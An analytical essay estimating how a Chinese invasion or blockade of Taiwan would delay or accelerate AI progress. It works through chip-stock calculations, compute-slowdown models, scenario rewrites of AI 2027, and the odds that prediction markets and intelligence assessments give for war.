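The 15-year figure comes from the written introduction to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 podcast interview with two chip policy specialists. The introduction includes no calculation or source for the figure, which assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry, including the smaller companies that dominate the supply of some materials, and that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars.

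In the interview, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, thought that new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years to build and might not have good yields (the share of chips that work) once they opened. In the worst case, he said, the rest of the world would also lose Taiwan's engineers and have to relearn methods that TSMC keeps secret, which would leave it "a decade behind, at least." The other guest, Hassan Khan, expected some of the foreign suppliers' staff in Taiwan to take their expertise to fabs elsewhere, though with some delay.

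The 20-month figure is harder to assess because *Taiwan war timelines* gives it in half a sentence and links to a report without naming or describing it. The figure presumably refers to the time a rival would need to match TSMC's technology, and that rival may still need years to make as many chips. The 15-year figure is about production and assumes the loss of an entire industry and its workforce, not just one company's technical lead, so both figures could be right about the same war.

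Fifteen years looks much too long for AI. The figure covers all chips, but AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025 and could outbid many other buyers for the remaining supply. According to ChinaTalk, TSMC made just over half of the world's semiconductors, so production would probably fall to early-2000s levels only if many fabs elsewhere also failed, for example because they lacked Taiwanese materials.

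The estimate is also four years old. One commenter on *Taiwan war timelines* expected a smaller slowdown now that TSMC's Arizona plant is running. TSMC also plans to make more advanced chips in Japan than it had intended, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025).

When defending his 2023 forecast, Ted Sanders estimated a delay of a handful of years, which falls between the two figures and is explicitly about AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* adds that a war would cause such a delay only if it came before companies had built enough hardware for transformative AGI. It also says production could be lost without a battle if Taiwan's government or citizens loyal to it sabotaged the fabs, or if investors stopped paying for new ones even after a peaceful takeover.

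Developers could also fall back on older chips. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason estimate that training an AI on chips made with older processes, such as those of the Chinese foundry SMIC, could cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as using the newest ones. In the AI 2027 compute forecast, the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year, so it takes roughly three to four years to grow 10- to 20-fold. A developer with a fixed budget and only old chips would be set back by about that long. This assumes older fabs could supply enough chips, which higher spending alone would not guarantee.

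### The chip stock after a year of war

Even if Taiwan's exports stopped completely on January 1, 2027, factories elsewhere could keep making some AI chips. The table therefore adjusts Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 by assuming that a war stops 80% or 90% of the new supply.

| | No war | War stops 80% of new supply | War stops 90% of new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of 2027 | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
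| Added during 2027 | 60 million | 12 million | 6 million |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 100 million | 52 million | 46 million |
| When the stock would have reached that size without war | End of December 2027 | Mid-April 2027 | Late February 2027 |

After a year of war, the world would have about half the compute in the forecast. Assuming steady exponential growth during 2027, the stock would be eight and a half to ten months behind schedule, as the last row shows.

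The length of the delay depends on how fast the surviving factories expand. If they never expanded, they would need 5 to 10 years to make the 60 million H100e that Dean's forecast adds in 2027 alone, so the delay could be nearly a decade. If they doubled their production every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), the stock would reach 100 million H100e between mid-2029 and spring 2030, about one and a half to two and a half years later than forecast. Doubling would be difficult because the new packaging plants in Arizona are still under construction.

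### From lost compute to lost progress

Halving the compute would not necessarily halve the rate of AI progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to more compute and the other half to better algorithms. If compute stopped growing but researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate, AI would progress half as fast as before. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress could slow too.

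*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI can complete on its own half of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic also used the trend in this measure. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, AI time horizons doubled about every seven months.

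The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use that compute. In the second, researchers improve A by running experiments that use compute E. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve.

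If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times that rate, so both sources of progress depend on growth in compute. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at roughly constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two rates are proportional, which means that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

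To test part of their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, a line with the same slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test. Adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line shows some signs of leveling off.

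They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In the model, an AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for the more reliable AI because more of the progress toward it comes after the slowdown begins. A war would likewise cause little delay to abilities that AI was about to reach and a long delay to those further off.

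Their web app converts any projection of compute into a projection of time horizons, so a forecaster could enter a compute path that reflects a war over Taiwan. The proportional rule can also be applied by hand. In the table above, the stock grows 2.5-fold in a peaceful 2027 but only 1.15- to 1.3-fold during a war. On a logarithmic scale, that is 15% to 29% of normal growth, so a year of war would bring about two to three and a half months of normal progress.

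The proportional rule is probably too pessimistic for the first year, because it assumes that algorithmic progress has already settled at its new, slower rate. After a sudden stop in compute growth, researchers could keep finding improvements with the chips they have. The second equation implies a gradual slowdown. If compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for half of all progress, then algorithmic progress would take about 13 months to fall to half its former speed. Developers would make about 35% of a normal year's total progress in the first year and 21% in the second, while the proportional rule gives zero for both.

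All these figures depend on the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips. METR's November 2026 finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes the assumption less safe than it was a year earlier. Time horizons also grew about twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as before, although compute did not. If AI labor can replace much of the missing compute, a war would delay AI less. But automated researchers also run on chips, so a shortage would limit how many a company could use.

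A delay in time horizons also differs from a delay in AGI. METR (2026) warns that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require collaboration, so even an AI with a three-year horizon might not be able to replace a person on a three-year project. METR also notes that AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth in horizons has to accelerate at some point. Nobody has enough data to say when this would happen or how a chip shortage would affect it.

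Estimating the delay from a war also requires an accurate peacetime forecast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On current trends a developer would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. A forecaster who compared a war scenario with current trends would attribute to the war up to five years of delay that would have happened anyway.

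### A rewrite that asks who would win

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adds a war to AI 2027 and simulates the results. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Its author considers the destruction of Taiwan's chip industry in March or November 2026. Both dates have now passed, but the reasoning would apply to a later one.

At the starting point, May 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031. The invasion leaves both countries with only the chips they make themselves. The author estimates that this cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The American government may respond by giving OpenBrain its competitors' chips,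 a one-time 2.5-fold increase in compute equal to about nine months of OpenBrain's normal growth.

The author ran two versions. In one, the speed of progress rises with the square root of a company's compute, so half the compute gives 71% of the speed. In the other, speed is proportional to compute, because AI systems do the research and each needs chips.

In the square-root version, if China also steals an advanced American AI, a March invasion cuts the American lead to three months and a November invasion cuts it to eight. In the proportional version, DeepCent matches OpenBrain's total computing by mid-2028 or late 2028. If OpenBrain doesn't receive its competitors' chips, DeepCent catches up in early 2028 after a November invasion. The author concludes that an American company would have little or no time to stop and fix a misaligned AI the way OpenBrain does in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

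These are dates at which China catches up, so they don't show how much later superintelligence would arrive. The square-root rule also has a weak basis. The author takes it from AI 2027's statement that compute accounts for half of past progress, but that statement is about growth in compute and doesn't cover how fast a company with a fixed stock of chips would advance. Under the rule, a company whose compute stopped growing would progress at a constant speed forever. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, its progress would gradually fade. The two approaches' results differ moderately for a blockade of a few months and completely for a loss that lasts a decade.

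The assumption about China matters even more. In the simulation, DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year despite the invasion. By the time DeepCent catches up after a November 2026 invasion, its compute has grown about 22-fold on Chinese chips alone. Yet in AI 2027, nearly half of the computing power China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from smuggled or imported chips. Without those, China would probably catch up later, if at all.

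Other writers also expect the West to lose more than China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive advantage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the AI race. In about a third of the exercise's most recent games, China's military seized TSMC's factories, mainly to get compute. The seizures set Western companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained compute by restarting production.

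Real factories would be much harder to restart. Breckenfeld told ChinaTalk that China could not simply take over TSMC's abilities, because they depend on engineers who might refuse to work for an occupier. He also doubted that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, would send engineers to help. Yadav and Reason point out that the machines need constant maintenance and that Taiwanese staff could quietly ruin the masks or contaminate the machines' optics.

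*Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might even keep much of its lead, because it would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel's factories, and would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The balance between the two countries depends on which expands its own production faster. The post calls for a proper model of this, which the simulation does not provide because it assumes fixed fivefold growth.

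### A rewrite that stops in 2027

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* describes the war's effects on AI in more detail. After TSMC's engineers destroy their factory in late 2026, the United States and China both rush to build a replacement, but even the most optimistic plans take more than four years. OpenBrain still has the world's largest computing cluster but can't train a model more than ten times the size of its current ones. The American president limits the share of chips OpenBrain may use for itself, so that some remain for other industries, while China pools its chips to catch up.

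In early 2027 DeepCent builds an AI slightly better than its best human researcher. Chinese officials hope that thousands of copies will work like thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think so much alike that they are about as useful as ten very fast colleagues, and research speeds up threefold. By late 2027 improvements in efficiency are also slowing, and the story ends with the world heading into an AI winter, a period of low progress and interest.

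A chip shortage therefore stops AI in the story only if AI labor adds little, an assumption that one commenter found very questionable and considered an important crux. If the AI copies could pursue different ideas, they might get much more from the existing chips, and researchers in the story think efficiency could still improve about a hundredfold.

Other events before the invasion also slow AI. In 2025 a trade war causes a severe depression, and many AI companies collapse. By early 2026 the United States has lost most of its access to Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain reuses old ones instead of ordering more. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the later slowdown the war caused. Estimating that would require a second version of the story with the same depression but no invasion.

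Daniel Kokotajlo, who had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, replied that this one was the frontrunner in overall quality but didn't meet his bar, mainly because it ended too soon. He agreed that losing Taiwanese chip production could plausibly prevent AGI in 2027, but asked "what about 2028 and 2029?" He wanted the author to continue the story with a best guess of when AGI would arrive and how things would end for humanity.

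His objection is a good one. The story ends a year after the invasion, so readers learn that AI is delayed but not whether the delay lasts two years or fifteen. The replacement factories, the story's main constraint, would not open until about 2031. It is even unclear what is delayed, since most people in the story already agree in late 2026 that AGI has been achieved, although no AI can yet improve itself quickly and outperform people at everything.

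Another commenter thought that after Taiwan's destruction, merged American and Chinese projects would each develop similarly poorly aligned AI by 2030 or earlier. His model, which he admitted was oversimplified, assumes that the United States makes no new chips and that China adds a constant amount of compute each year. His date is about two to three years later than the arrival of superintelligence in AI 2027, so he expects only a short delay even though he expects Taiwan's fabs to be destroyed.

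### The case that war would speed AI up

Some people, including one critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, think a war could make advanced AI arrive sooner, because governments might start emergency programs and spend far more than private investors.

Chip manufacturing already limits developers' expansion in peacetime, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, and company leaders' statements to investors. More money alone would therefore not make up for the loss of TSMC. It would mostly raise the price of the remaining chips until new factories opened.

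AI developers would also have to compete with other users for chips. Industries that use chips directly in production account for almost $6 trillion of the world's output, according to the Bloomberg Economics study published in Insurance Journal (2026). A government at war would need chips for weapons and might want to keep car factories and telephone networks running. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the president restricts AI for a similar reason.

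A government could quickly pool the chips that already exist. In the calculation above, the world has 46 to 52 million H100e after a year of war. If the leading American company had a fifth of them, it would have about 9 to 10 million. If combining American companies multiplied that by 2.5, as in the invasion rewrite, the total would be 23 to 26 million. That is more than the 15 to 20 million Dean expected the leading company to have at the end of 2027 without a war.

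A single national project could therefore have more compute after a year of war than a company would have had in peacetime. If the peacetime company's compute kept growing 2.25-fold a year, it would overtake the project within about eight months. The estimate also assumes that the government could quickly move chips from serving companies' paying customers to research.

A war could speed up the arrival of an AI that was already close, but delay one that needed several more years of growth in compute. When most forecasters expected AGI in the 2030s or later, the loss of chips was clearly the larger effect. The speed-up deserves more weight now that the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But a government could also pool its companies' chips without a war, as the president does in AI 2027's slowdown ending, so estimates should count only the increased chance of that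 decision as an effect of the war.

In a comment on the prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, one trader argues that the fighting would probably end before military research could speed up AI enough to outweigh the chip shortage. The shortage would outlast the fighting because fabs take years to rebuild, while emergency budgets might shrink soon after a ceasefire.

Pooling also works only if the data centers survive. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that mutual sabotage by the United States and China could delay AGI significantly. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expects a long delay in both countries if they destroy each other's power grids, even without nuclear strikes on cities. The commenter adds that an end to trade between them could cause an economic crisis that holds back AI in both. Such a war would reduce the stock of working chips below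 the 40 million that the calculation starts from, leaving little for either government to pool.

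## Prediction markets on war and on AI if war comes

A delay of several years matters to an AI forecast only if the war that would cause it is reasonably likely. Most published odds of a war over Taiwan come from three forecasting websites, and their numbers differ. Since mid-2025, their odds of an invasion by the end of 2027 have ranged from 10% to 22%.

### Odds from three websites

Polymarket users bet real money. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%. Manifold works much the same way but uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of betting, and the site combines these forecasts and scores each user for accuracy.

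The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) has a separate forecast for each of several deadlines. The 2025 forecast closed on January 1, 2025, so "by 2028" appears to mean by the end of 2027. Readers who take it to include 2028 would be off by a year when comparing it with the other sites.

Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* resolves the same way as a similar Metaculus question. According to a trader who looked up the rule, it requires China to deploy at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its control. Other traders asked whether a massive, successful blockade would count, and the market's creator referred them to Metaculus. One of them complained that this uncertainty made it hard to estimate a fair price.

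Two other Manifold markets have earlier deadlines. *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* requires an attack aimed at invasion, and a limited conflict that doesn't trigger a major war counts as No. *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* requires a large, sustained operation and explicitly excludes blockades.

Polymarket's rule is broader in one respect. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks the contract, the contract pays out if China begins an offensive to take control of any territory that Taiwan's government administers, including any inhabited island. On April 11, 2026, Project Muninn, a website that tracks invasion risk, recorded Polymarket's prices for earlier deadlines.

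| Deadline | Event | Probability | Site | Date of reading | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Invasion | 9% | Polymarket | April 2026 | |
| End of 2026 | Invasion | 7% | Manifold | May 2026 | 24 |
| End of 2027 | Full-scale invasion | 10% | Metaculus | November 2025 | 886 |
| End of 2027 | Invasion, including inhabited islands | 13% | Polymarket | July 2026 | |
| End of 2027 | Attempted invasion | 20% | Manifold | July 2025 | 474 |
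| End of 2029 | Full-scale invasion | 25% | Metaculus | February 2025 | 606 |
| End of 2029 | Full-scale invasion | 32% | Manifold | May 2026 | 938 |
| End of 2029 | Full-scale blockade | 40% | Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 |
| End of 2034 | Full-scale invasion | 35% | Metaculus | February 2025 | 606 |
| End of 2034 | Full-scale blockade | 70% | Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 |

The blockade figures may matter most to an AI forecaster, because a blockade could stop chip exports without counting as an invasion under any of the invasion questions. However, they come from far fewer people than the main invasion figures. Metaculus's long-range numbers have also moved a good deal. McGuire took an invasion figure of 37% from the site, while another reading put the ten-year chance of an invasion at about 25% and of a blockade at about 50%.

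Adding the invasion and blockade odds together would overstate the chance of at least one happening, since an invasion would probably come with a blockade. If the Metaculus figures for the end of 2029 had held at the same time, that chance would have been between 40%, if every invasion included a blockade, and 65%, if the two never occurred together.

Other published figures are higher. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes Manifold probabilities of about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet on that view. One Manifold trader cited a 2025 estimate from the forecasting group Sentinel of a 43% chance that China would attempt an invasion by 2030, with individual forecasters ranging from 20% to 70%. The 80% figure on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site is only the starting value that one user, HatCat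 (2025), gave a proposed question, *Will China invade Taiwan before 2030?*

Project Muninn's own estimate is 6–10% for one year and 15–22% for five. The five-year range implies that the annual risk will fall, because a constant 6–10% a year would compound to 27–41% over five years. The site bases its estimate partly on Polymarket's prices, so the estimate isn't independent of them.

### Intelligence assessments and expert opinion

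The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a yearly assessment of threats to the United States. The March 2026 edition, ODNI (2026), concludes that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It adds that Chinese officials regard a landing as extremely challenging and likely to fail if the United States intervenes.

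The assessment gives no probability, and its conclusion about 2027 covers only invasion. It is consistent with a market price of 13%, because Beijing could still make a plan it doesn't have now. ODNI expects Beijing to weigh its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention, all of which could change. Some China experts rejected the assessment altogether and called its conclusion about 2027 faulty, according to The Washington Times (2026).

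A later report suggests the risk might rise in 2028. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story from October 1, reports that people familiar with American thinking describe an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely. One reason is that an anti-corruption campaign has set back the Chinese military, leaving only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. The other is that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government. One official said 2028 "becomes pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again.

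All the market readings in the table predate this story, so current prices for the end of 2027 may be lower. The story is also a reason not to assume that the yearly risk implied by those prices stays the same in later years. Polymarket's 13% is equivalent to about 9% a year. If Polymarket's 13% and Manifold's 32% before 2030 were both right, the risk in 2028 and 2029 would be about 12% a year. The Metaculus forecasts of February 2025 instead imply that the risk falls after 2029, from almost 6% a year to about 3%.

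Academic work provides few numbers to check these against. In *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, written for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, von Sydow (2024) reviewed forecasts published between 2013 and 2023. He found that experts thought the risk had grown but still considered it low overall, and that all of them thought a blockade more likely than an invasion. Few gave a probability or a date, and no public study used a statistical model to estimate the odds. The works he reviewed attributed the growing risk mainly to China's military buildup and its rivalry with the United States.

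Two surveys in the review come closer to a probability. In 2022, CSIS asked 64 China experts about the next ten years. 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of an invasion, and 8% thought an invasion likely or very likely. These figures are shares of experts rather than probabilities, and an expert who answered "likely" could have meant a chance anywhere from 55% to 90%. In 2023, another survey asked 354 international relations experts for the chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Their median answer was 10–19%.

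von Sydow also lists warnings from prominent officials. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 that China could invade within two years, and in 2023 he gave it another two. In 2022 an American admiral thought the window could open that year or the next. All three periods passed without an invasion. A warning that something could happen is hard to prove wrong, but these are a reason to discount confident near-term dates.

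### Why the numbers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an invasion. Polymarket's contract would pay out if Chinese forces landed on Kinmen, a group of islands close to the mainland coast, even though the landings would leave every TSMC fab untouched. Those landings would not count under the 1,000-troop rule, and neither would a missile attack that destroyed the fabs without a landing. The invasion questions are therefore an imprecise measure of the risk to chip production.

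Another Polymarket contract is much easier to satisfy. According to Struct's *China x Taiwan military clash before 2027*, it resolves to "Yes" if the two militaries exchange any fire by the end of 2026, with exceptions such as warning shots. A short fight between two patrol boats would be enough, so quoting "the odds of a clash" without the rule could easily mislead readers about the risk of war.

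Differences in how the questions define the event can't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecast for a six-month period was 1%. Four months later, Polymarket's price for an invasion within less than six months was 7%. RAND's question excluded the outlying islands, but it included blockades, which most experts consider more likely than an invasion.

The peace that followed is only weak evidence for RAND's figure, because a forecaster who gave war a 1% chance and one who gave it 7% would both have expected peace, with 99% and 93% confidence respectively.

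Polymarket's April prices were 4% for the end of June, 7% for the end of September and 9% for the end of December. If the risk had stayed at the level that the June price implied, the December price should have been almost 13%. The more likely explanation is that people overpaid for the shortest contract, as bettors often do for unlikely outcomes with large payoffs. Traders may instead have thought the spring was especially dangerous, since China had reserved large areas of airspace until early May without announcing an exercise, but those areas were not near the Taiwan Strait.

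Other traders have little reason to correct such prices. In July 2026, Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2027 was 13%, so a bet against one cost 87 cents and would pay $1 about 17 months later if none happened. If the true chance of an invasion was 8%, the average payout would be 92 cents, a return of about 4% a year, with an 8% chance of losing the whole stake. Many investors could do as well elsewhere with less risk.

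Thin trading makes prices noisier. Value the Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* calculates that a $9,148 bet would have moved the end-of-June contract by 5 percentage points. The price was then 2.6 cents, so that bet could have almost tripled it. For the end-of-2027 contract, Orrery recorded $16,400 of trades in a day and advised readers to treat a one-point move as unreliable. The end-of-2026 contract was traded more heavily, with a total of $19.6 million by April.

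Using play money probably affects the forecasts less than it seems. Manifold's users can't lose anything of real value, and one who bet against an invasion wrote that the worst outcome would be to lose some mana, the site's play money. But Manifold's probability of an invasion by the end of 2026 was slightly below Polymarket's. Metaculus, where nobody bets, has the lowest probability for the end of 2027.

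Some bettors may also have inside information. Francis (2026) reports in *Prediction Market Odds* that large Polymarket bets on unlikely military events win 52% of the time, and suggests that classified leaks may be the reason. Such leaks could make a price more accurate in the last days before an attack, but they would help little in estimating the odds for 2029, because even Xi may not yet know what he will decide.

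The lower figures for the end of 2027 have better support, because Manifold's 20% and 22% are older and both the intelligence assessment and the later Reuters story point to a smaller number. There is much less evidence about the years after 2027, so a range of 25–32% for an invasion by the end of 2029 probably understates the uncertainty.

### Questions about war and AI together

At least two Metaculus questions about Taiwan are conditional, but neither is about AI. The 1,260 forecasters on *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of an American military response at 65%. *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* is about how likely an invasion would be if China renounced force.

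Questions that combine war and AI appear to be rare. The clearest example is Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, which stood at 18% with 15 traders. Its creator wanted to know whether the disruption to chip supply or the boost from military research would have the larger effect. The other 82% covers both a war that delays AI and one that makes no difference to the date.

If there is no war, the market resolves N/A and traders get their mana back. If there is a war and AGI has not already arrived, the creator will use Metaculus question 5121, on the date of AGI. If AGI has already arrived, the creator will look for some other measure. The market runs until 2070.

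The creator doesn't explain in the description how they would use the Metaculus question. The obvious method, comparing its forecast just before the war starts with its forecast soon after, could understate the war's effect because the earlier forecast may already allow for a war. For example, if forecasters expect AGI in 2032 without a war and in 2035 with one, and think a war has a one in three chance, their average forecast is 2033. When the war starts, the forecast moves to 2035, a shift of only two years, although they expect the war to delay AGI by three.

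One commenter objected that nobody can know what would have happened without the war. With 15 traders, no clear way to settle the bet and a possible wait of more than forty years, the 18% is closer to a small opinion poll than to a market price. It is still consistent with the view of most writers on the subject that the loss of chips would be the larger effect.

### How a conditional market works

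Suppose traders can bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2035 if a war over Taiwan begins before 2030. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, war comes in 200, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 80 of those 200. The chance of AGI by 2035 given a war is therefore 40%, so the fair price is 40 cents on the dollar.

A trader who buys at 40 cents gains 60 cents in 80 futures and loses 40 cents in 120. In the other 800, no war begins and the site returns the 40 cents. Total gains and losses are both $48, so the price is fair. A second market could cover the same question on the condition that no war begins. If AGI arrives in 540 of the 800 peaceful futures, the fair price there is 67.5 cents.

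The refund also explains why such markets attract few traders. If the price is wrong by 10 cents, a trader who spots the error can expect to earn only 2 cents, because the bet is void four times out of five. Manifold's question *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the United Kingdom respond* has the same feature, since it resolves as ambiguous if there is no invasion before 2035.

### Why the price gap is not the effect of war

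In the example, the two prices differ by 27.5 cents. This would mean that a war lowers the chance of AGI by 27.5 percentage points only if the futures with a war were otherwise like those without one. They may not be, since a fiercer AI race could make both war and early AGI more likely. The next table splits the same 1,000 futures by the kind of race.

| | Fierce race | Calm race | All futures |
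|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Futures with a war | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 with a war | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 without a war | 90% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Difference | 40 points | 40 points | 27.5 points |

War lowers the chance of AGI by 40 percentage points in either kind of race, but the market prices show a gap of only 27.5 points. The gap understates the effect of war because three-quarters of the wars happen in the fierce race, where AGI is likely to come early anyway.

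The gap between the two prices can even have the wrong sign. If a war lowered the chance of AGI by only 10 points in each column, the price would be 70 cents with a war and 67.5 cents without one. Both prices would be correct, but a reader could conclude that war brings AGI forward when it delays AGI in every case.

If wars are more common in a slow race, as in Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the prices overstate the war's harm instead. Keeping the 10-point effect but swapping the numbers of wars in fast and slow races gives prices of 50 cents with a war and 72.5 cents without. The gap of 22.5 cents is more than twice the war's actual effect.

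Questions about a war that comes before AGI have another problem. War can appear to delay AGI even if the two are unrelated, because the longer AGI takes, the more time there is for a war to come first. Suppose AGI is equally likely to take two years or ten, and the chance of war is 5% a year in either case. A war comes first in about 10% of the two-year futures and 40% of the ten-year ones. AGI then takes 8.4 years on average when a war comes first and 5.2 years otherwise, a difference of more than three years even though war causes no delay.

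Conditional prices are still useful, because they are the two AI probabilities that the branch formula uses, whatever the reason for the gap between them. But the gap can mislead someone who uses it to make a decision, such as how much a country should spend on stockpiling chips, because that decision depends on what the war itself would do.

### What AGI-date questions assume about war

Metaculus question 5121 defines AGI by what a system can do, without reference to war, so forecasters should allow for the risk of a war when they choose a date, as should panelists in the LEAP survey. The format that Metaculus used to link a Chinese renunciation of force with an invasion could also link an invasion with the date of AGI.

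## Whether published war odds are large enough to change AI forecasts

Leaving a war out of an AI forecast matters only if the war has a fair chance of starting before the AI arrives. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written in early 2026, argues that a war over Taiwan does. It claims that a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI years before AGI arrives, not that one is likely. It says a model can reasonably leave such shocks out, but that forecasters should say when they do this and estimate the chance of a shock if that chance is significant.

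### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the post's claim that the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. He was "saddened" that readers took this from the group's new model, and he linked to a graph of his and Eli Lifland's forecasts over time. The author explained that the claim came from running the model with Lifland's settings, which put superintelligence in 2034, and changed the sentence to refer to "some of the forecasters." The author also conceded that a median in the early 2030s leaves half the probability on earlier dates.

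Another commenter doubted that the correction affected the argument. By this commenter's reading, neither forecaster gave the Automated Coder more than a 27% chance of arriving by January 2028. So if China invaded in January 2027, the leading company would probably still need far more compute to build one and would have no way to get it.

Much of the other discussion was about how Taiwan might defend itself. One commenter wondered whether Taiwan, which had a secret nuclear weapons program until the late 1980s, might start another. Someone replied that trying to would make war highly probable. Such a war would be the kind the post considers, because AI would play no part in starting it.

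### How often war would come first

Suppose that war and AGI each arrive at a constant rate, h and k per year. At any moment before either has happened, the odds that the next event is a war are h to k. The chance that war comes first is therefore

h / (h + k)

Both rates can be calculated from published forecasts. If the chance of war within n years is P, the war rate is h = −ln(1 − P) / n. If the median wait for AGI is m years, the AGI rate is k = ln 2 / m. These are continuous rates, so they are slightly higher than the yearly chances they produce. For example, a war rate of 10% a year gives a 9.5% chance of war within one year.

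The post quotes Manifold's 37% chance of an invasion before 2030, which was about four years away, so the annual invasion rate, h, is about 0.115. If the median time to superintelligence is eight years, its annual rate, k, is 0.087, and an invasion comes first in 57% of cases. A lower Metaculus estimate, 25% in ten years, makes h about 0.029 and reduces the chance that an invasion comes first to 25%.

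The author guessed that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence around 2030. With that date, the chance that an invasion comes first is 40% at the Manifold rate and 14% at the Metaculus rate. Kokotajlo was right that the dates mattered, but the risk is large enough to mention even with his own date.

Since then, most of the AI dates have moved closer. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so their median is about a year away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at a little under 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Those views suggest a median about a year and a half away. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

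The odds of war have changed less. Polymarket's odds of 13% by the end of 2027, which Orrery recorded in July, work out to about 10% a year. Manifold's odds of a full-scale invasion before 2030 were 35% in April and 32% in May, and the May figure also implies about 10% a year. The Metaculus forecast from November 2025 implies about 5% a year, and RAND's, which includes blockades, implies about 2%.

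| AI forecast | Median wait | War first at 2% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | 1 year | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Mowshowitz, the same milestone | 1.5 years | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2.5 years | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| Superintelligence, as the post dated it | 8 years | 19% | 37% | 54% |

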